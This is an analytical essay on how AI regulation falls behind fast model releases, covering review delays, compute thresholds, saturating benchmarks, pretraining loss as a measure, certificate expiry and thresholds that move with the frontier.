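Frontier developers replace their models quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, dates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro to 5 March. GPT-5.5 came next, and GPT-5.6 went to its first users in late June. By 16 September, GPT-6 Astra was leading Epoch's index of model capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On 17 November, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore released at least six new versions in the 341 days after GPT-5.2 Pro, or about one every 57 days.

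| Waiting period | Length | New OpenAI versions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited release to clearance | 12 days | 0.2 |
| Government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 0.5 |
| Government access under Senator Warner's proposal | 45 days | 0.8 |
| Government access under the rejected May draft | Up to 90 days | 1.6 |
| Median FDA review by the 510(k) route in 2024 | 151 days | 2.6 |
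| Earliest date to ask the European Commission to reconsider designating a model | Six months | 3.2 |

Long reviews don't have to make releases less frequent, because reviews can overlap. If testers could examine two models at once, OpenAI could still release a model every eight weeks with a 90-day review, though each would come out 90 days later than without a review. If testers could examine only one at a time, they would finish four reviews a year while OpenAI submitted six models, and the backlog would keep growing.

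Many model updates are small. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 on its index and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, with an error range of 153.7 to 159.7 for the latter. A full review of each would have cost the same, and the second review might have found nothing new.

Tying an approval to a version can also keep better software out of use. IDEMIA Public Security says its August 2026 algorithm made over 40 percent fewer identification errors on NIST's visa and border photos than the one it submitted in 2025. An agency that had to keep using the 2025 version until officials approved the new one would make at least two-thirds more of those errors.

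### Which updates need a new approval

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider decided on in advance and described in the technical documentation don't require a new assessment.

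A company that retrains its face search software would therefore have to check whether the software still met the requirements. The company judges this first and has a reason to call the change minor. It is less clear what happens when a police force lowers the match threshold. This doesn't alter the software, but in the British test, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 made wrong matches about eight times as common in searches for Black women. A provider could avoid disputes over such changes by declaring the range of thresholds it had tested.

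The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models count a model as the same one whatever its developer does to it after the main training run, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on would count as one. The Commission again uses compute to judge changes by another company, which becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

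This test spares nearly every small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model. But for the hypothetical model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, a third is 3.2 × 10^25. A firm could use 3 × 10^25 operations to change that model, three times the amount that triggers the EU's strictest duties for a model built from scratch, and still not count as its provider. Because the test measures only the size of a modification, a firm could also make a small but dangerous one, such as removing the model's safeguards, without counting as its provider.

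The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. Other changes go through the normal process.

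The maker of a polyp detector might plan to retrain it every year on recordings from new brands of camera. The plan could say that the company will release an update only if the update finds at least as many polyps as the approved version, with no more false alarms, on a sealed set of recordings. The reviewer checks this procedure once and doesn't have to check each update.

This would suit face recognition, since a vendor can run the same photographs through every version. It suits frontier models less because developers often can't predict what more training will produce, as with the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. A plan could instead name results that would end the permission, such as completing more than a set share of hacking tasks. That works only while the tasks are hard enough for different models to get different scores.

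### Tests that nearly every product passes

According to NIST's 2018 report on one-to-many matching, the most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent for the best algorithm in 2014 and 5 percent in 2010. In 2022, Virginia's legislators set a maximum miss rate of 2 percent. That limit would have excluded the best algorithm of 2014, but it was ten times the miss rate of the best algorithm of 2018.

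Face recognition tests are easy to update. NIST can set a lower false match rate or use harder photographs. If a law set its limit relative to the current best algorithm, such as no more than five times its misses, the limit would tighten automatically. However, a vendor could then lose its approval because a competitor improved.

Tests of general knowledge and reasoning have gone out of date faster. Phan and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from difficult questions in many academic fields, and the best score on the full set was 8 percent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2. That is a very large increase in 22 months, though it somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Fable used tools and because Phan and colleagues had removed questions that leading models could already answer, which lowered the first scores.

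When a test becomes too easy, the effect depends on what a high score does. If a high score earns approval, every model passes. If a high score brings a model under the rule, as with the hacking test in the June order, every new model is covered and the test becomes a category rule. It also no longer distinguishes a model that is good at hacking from one that is much better. A law written in early 2025 requiring a license for any model scoring above 40 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam* would have covered no models at first, but would cover the strongest ones now.

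Tests also seem to be going out of date faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score on its index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, a test that can distinguish models across a 42-point range would last three years instead of seven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

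In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that the abilities models need for AI research are "getting harder to measure". A task that leading models still fail may take a skilled person days, and the tester has to pay skilled people to write it, attempt it and check the answers. A regulator's costs therefore rise even if it has no more models to test.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

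The EU set its threshold of 10^25 operations when only a few models had reached it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the American threshold of 10^26. They projected the total compute available for AI and the share that developers would use for training, then divided that training compute among large and small runs in the same proportions as in the past. They also expected more models to cross these thresholds each year than the year before.

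The forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing compute as they have in the past. If they use more of it for reinforcement learning or for answering users' questions, the same number of chips will support fewer big training runs.

The forecast is hard to check because nobody seems to publish a complete current count. Epoch AI lists 33 models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, but its list stops around the middle of 2025. If the total grew at a steady rate from 33 to the median forecast, it would be about 66 at the end of 2026. The low and high forecasts give about 54 and 86, and a count outside that range would be good evidence that the forecast is inaccurate. The obvious place to check would be the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish.

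Even a current list would be uncertain for models near the threshold. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus. If that is off by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is either 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, or 3.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

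The American threshold is going out of date in the same way. The first model Epoch AI believed had passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. These counts include only models that Epoch AI considers notable and treat all later versions of a trained model as one, so a law that counted each version would cover many more.

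Regulators can raise a compute threshold as models grow, but each increase soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would offset only about 17 months of growth. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was already above the 10^25 threshold when it came out in March 2023.

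### Getting the same ability from less compute

Bigger training runs carry ordinary models over the threshold, but better methods also let strong models stay under it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar estimates of this efficiency gain, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher one. The last column below shows how long it would take before a developer could use only 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26.

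| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to need ten times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: compute halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 25 months |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | 4 times | 20 months |
| Catch-up estimate, low end | 16 times | 10 months |
| Catch-up estimate, high end | 60 times | 7 months |

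The catch-up figures come from trend lines fitted to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. They measure how fast the most efficient developers reproduce what others have already done, which is what matters to a regulator worried about small developers. But Epoch AI warns that all such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

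Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this directly. They trained small models with every combination of each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This is slower than every estimate in the table, but the largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the study covered only published methods, while laboratories may have better ones.

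If most of the gain does come from data, compute thresholds become less useful, because a developer can buy or copy a good dataset without using more chips.

Specialised models cause a similar problem. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate it anyway, partly because of its unusual input and output data. Its developer could reply that ESM3 isn't a general-purpose model, because it doesn't do general language tasks such as writing essays. Either way, the operation count is a poor measure of how dangerous a protein model is.

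As developers train models with more compute, a compute threshold has to rise to keep exempting ordinary models, but as training becomes more efficient, it has to fall to keep covering dangerous ones. A single threshold can't do both, so either many ordinary models have to file reports or some dangerous ones are exempt.

### Computation spent while people use the model

As OpenAI's o1 showed, a model can also do better by using more compute to answer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that none of the European, American or British thresholds he reviewed covers this use of compute. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one go might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute while answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are roughly right, a model with frontier abilities could be trained with about a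 hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold.

The comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 is more solid. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. If these scores are on the same scale as Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the 22-point gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

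Ansari wants the law to also apply when a model is used. He finds that companies already sell the technology behind 15 of 20 possible controls, such as monitoring and limiting requests. But none of them works against a government that runs a model itself, and a person who downloads a model and trains it further can remove the controls built into it. Monitoring requests also intrudes on customers' privacy in a way that counting training operations doesn't.

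### Measuring loss instead of compute

Another way to repair the definition is to measure what the operations achieve instead of counting them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He published the figures for 13 of OpenAI's models, all tested on the same unseen text from the company's own code.

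In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. It therefore fell further in the nine months to November than in the four years from 2022 to 2025. Under ordinary scaling laws, each further fall of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline. An official who judged the models only by growth in operation counts would have missed the change.

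In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the rate should drop back once the company has caught up. Figures from other developers would help to test this, because not all of them had OpenAI's trouble. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December.

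Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models improved a lot in that time, almost entirely through training after the pretraining stage. A regulator relying on a loss limit written in 2023 would have seen very little of this improvement until this year.

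Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. A regulator would need its own secret text and a way to correct for these differences. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems, and give them time to find better training methods. Loss looks useful as a second figure for companies to report, but a definition shouldn't rely on it alone.

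### Expiry dates and continuous testing

The simplest way to deal with old approvals is to give them an expiry date. Certificates that outside assessors issue under the AI Act last at most four years for systems on the high-risk list and five for AI in regulated products. Four years is a long time for face recognition. If errors kept falling by 40 percent a year, as IDEMIA's did on one test, the newest software after four years would make about an eighth as many errors as the certified version. But shorter periods cost vendors more, especially small ones, and a police force can't sensibly sign a five-year contract for software that may lose its approval after one year.

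A certificate with a fixed expiry date also has to be renewed even if the system hasn't changed, and stays valid until that date even if the system changed last week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one fails. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, like a company's governance, at long intervals, review big events like a new release when they happen, and continuously monitor things that change quickly, like a model's behaviour.

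That ties the frequency of checks to the speed of change. It also means a company can lose its approval at a time it doesn't control, perhaps because its users started doing something new.

Continuous testing also makes it more likely that a good system will fail by chance. Suppose a system is safely above the pass mark, but random variation gives it a 1 percent chance of failing any single test. If it is tested every week instead of once a year, its chance of failing at least once in the year rises from 1 percent to 41 percent (1 − 0.99^52). A regulator who suspended approval at the first failure would take many good systems off the market. Requiring two failures in a row cuts the chance of wrongly suspending the system during the year to about half a percent, if the results are independent, but it means catching a system that really has got worse a week later.

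### Definitions that move with the frontier

A category definition can also update automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more each year. A steady number would let an agency plan its staffing.

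A developer can't plan around this threshold so easily, because it depends on a competitor's training run that may be secret. The uncertainty works mostly in developers' favor, though, because the largest run to date can only grow, so a model below the threshold today will stay below it. Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so in early 2025 the threshold would have been a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. If the largest run has since kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold would now be nearly 8 × 10^26, eight times the current American threshold.

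A relative threshold also creates a risk for the public. A model that could help somebody attack a power grid would drop out of the category when another company trained something bigger, even though the model would be no safer. One company's enormous training run would relieve all its competitors of their duties. A relative threshold suits duties meant for whoever is exploring new territory, such as searching for risks nobody has seen, but it is a poor fit where the worry is a particular dangerous ability.

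Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as models no more than a year behind the best. This has the advantage of including cheap models with excellent results, but somebody has to decide how to measure a year behind. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. Subtracting a year's progress, at 14 points, puts the boundary at 152. Using the score of the best model of September 2025, GPT-5, puts it at 150. GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3, is within the frontier only under the second method, and its margin of error, 148.9 to 152.5, includes both boundaries. Its developer wouldn't know whether it had legal duties until somebody chose a method, and the answer could change each time a competitor released a model.

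### Letting officials update the rule

Legislators can let officials update a threshold, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. Officials can act faster than a parliament, but they don't always. Ansari notes that the AI Act gives the Commission no automatic formula for updating the threshold. Experts he cites recommended a threshold of 10^26 with regular reviews, but the Commission hasn't adopted it.

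Preparing a change properly also takes time. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), set up a pool of experts who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on six reports about classifying general-purpose models, one of them on compute thresholds. At the usual rate of growth, the largest training runs would have more than tripled in size over that period.

The European Commission can also use its judgment to designate a model below the threshold. It has said that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, though it calls its thinking on AI agents preliminary. This power is the best available way to cover a strong model trained with little compute. It is also the least predictable rule in the Act, because a developer can calculate how many operations training will take but can't know in advance whether officials will find its model too autonomous.

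An automatic formula would be easier for developers to plan around. If a law raised the threshold fivefold every January, for example, they would know the figure years ahead. But the formula would go wrong if the trend changed. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the size of the largest training run, and growth in the largest run then slows from fivefold a year to twofold. After two years, the threshold would be 2.5 times the size of the original largest run, and the largest run would be 4 times that size. After three years, the threshold would be 12.5 times the original size and the largest run only 8 times, so the law would cover no new models. Legislators could prevent that by letting officials suspend an increase, as long as the officials gave developers enough notice to plan a training run around the old figure.
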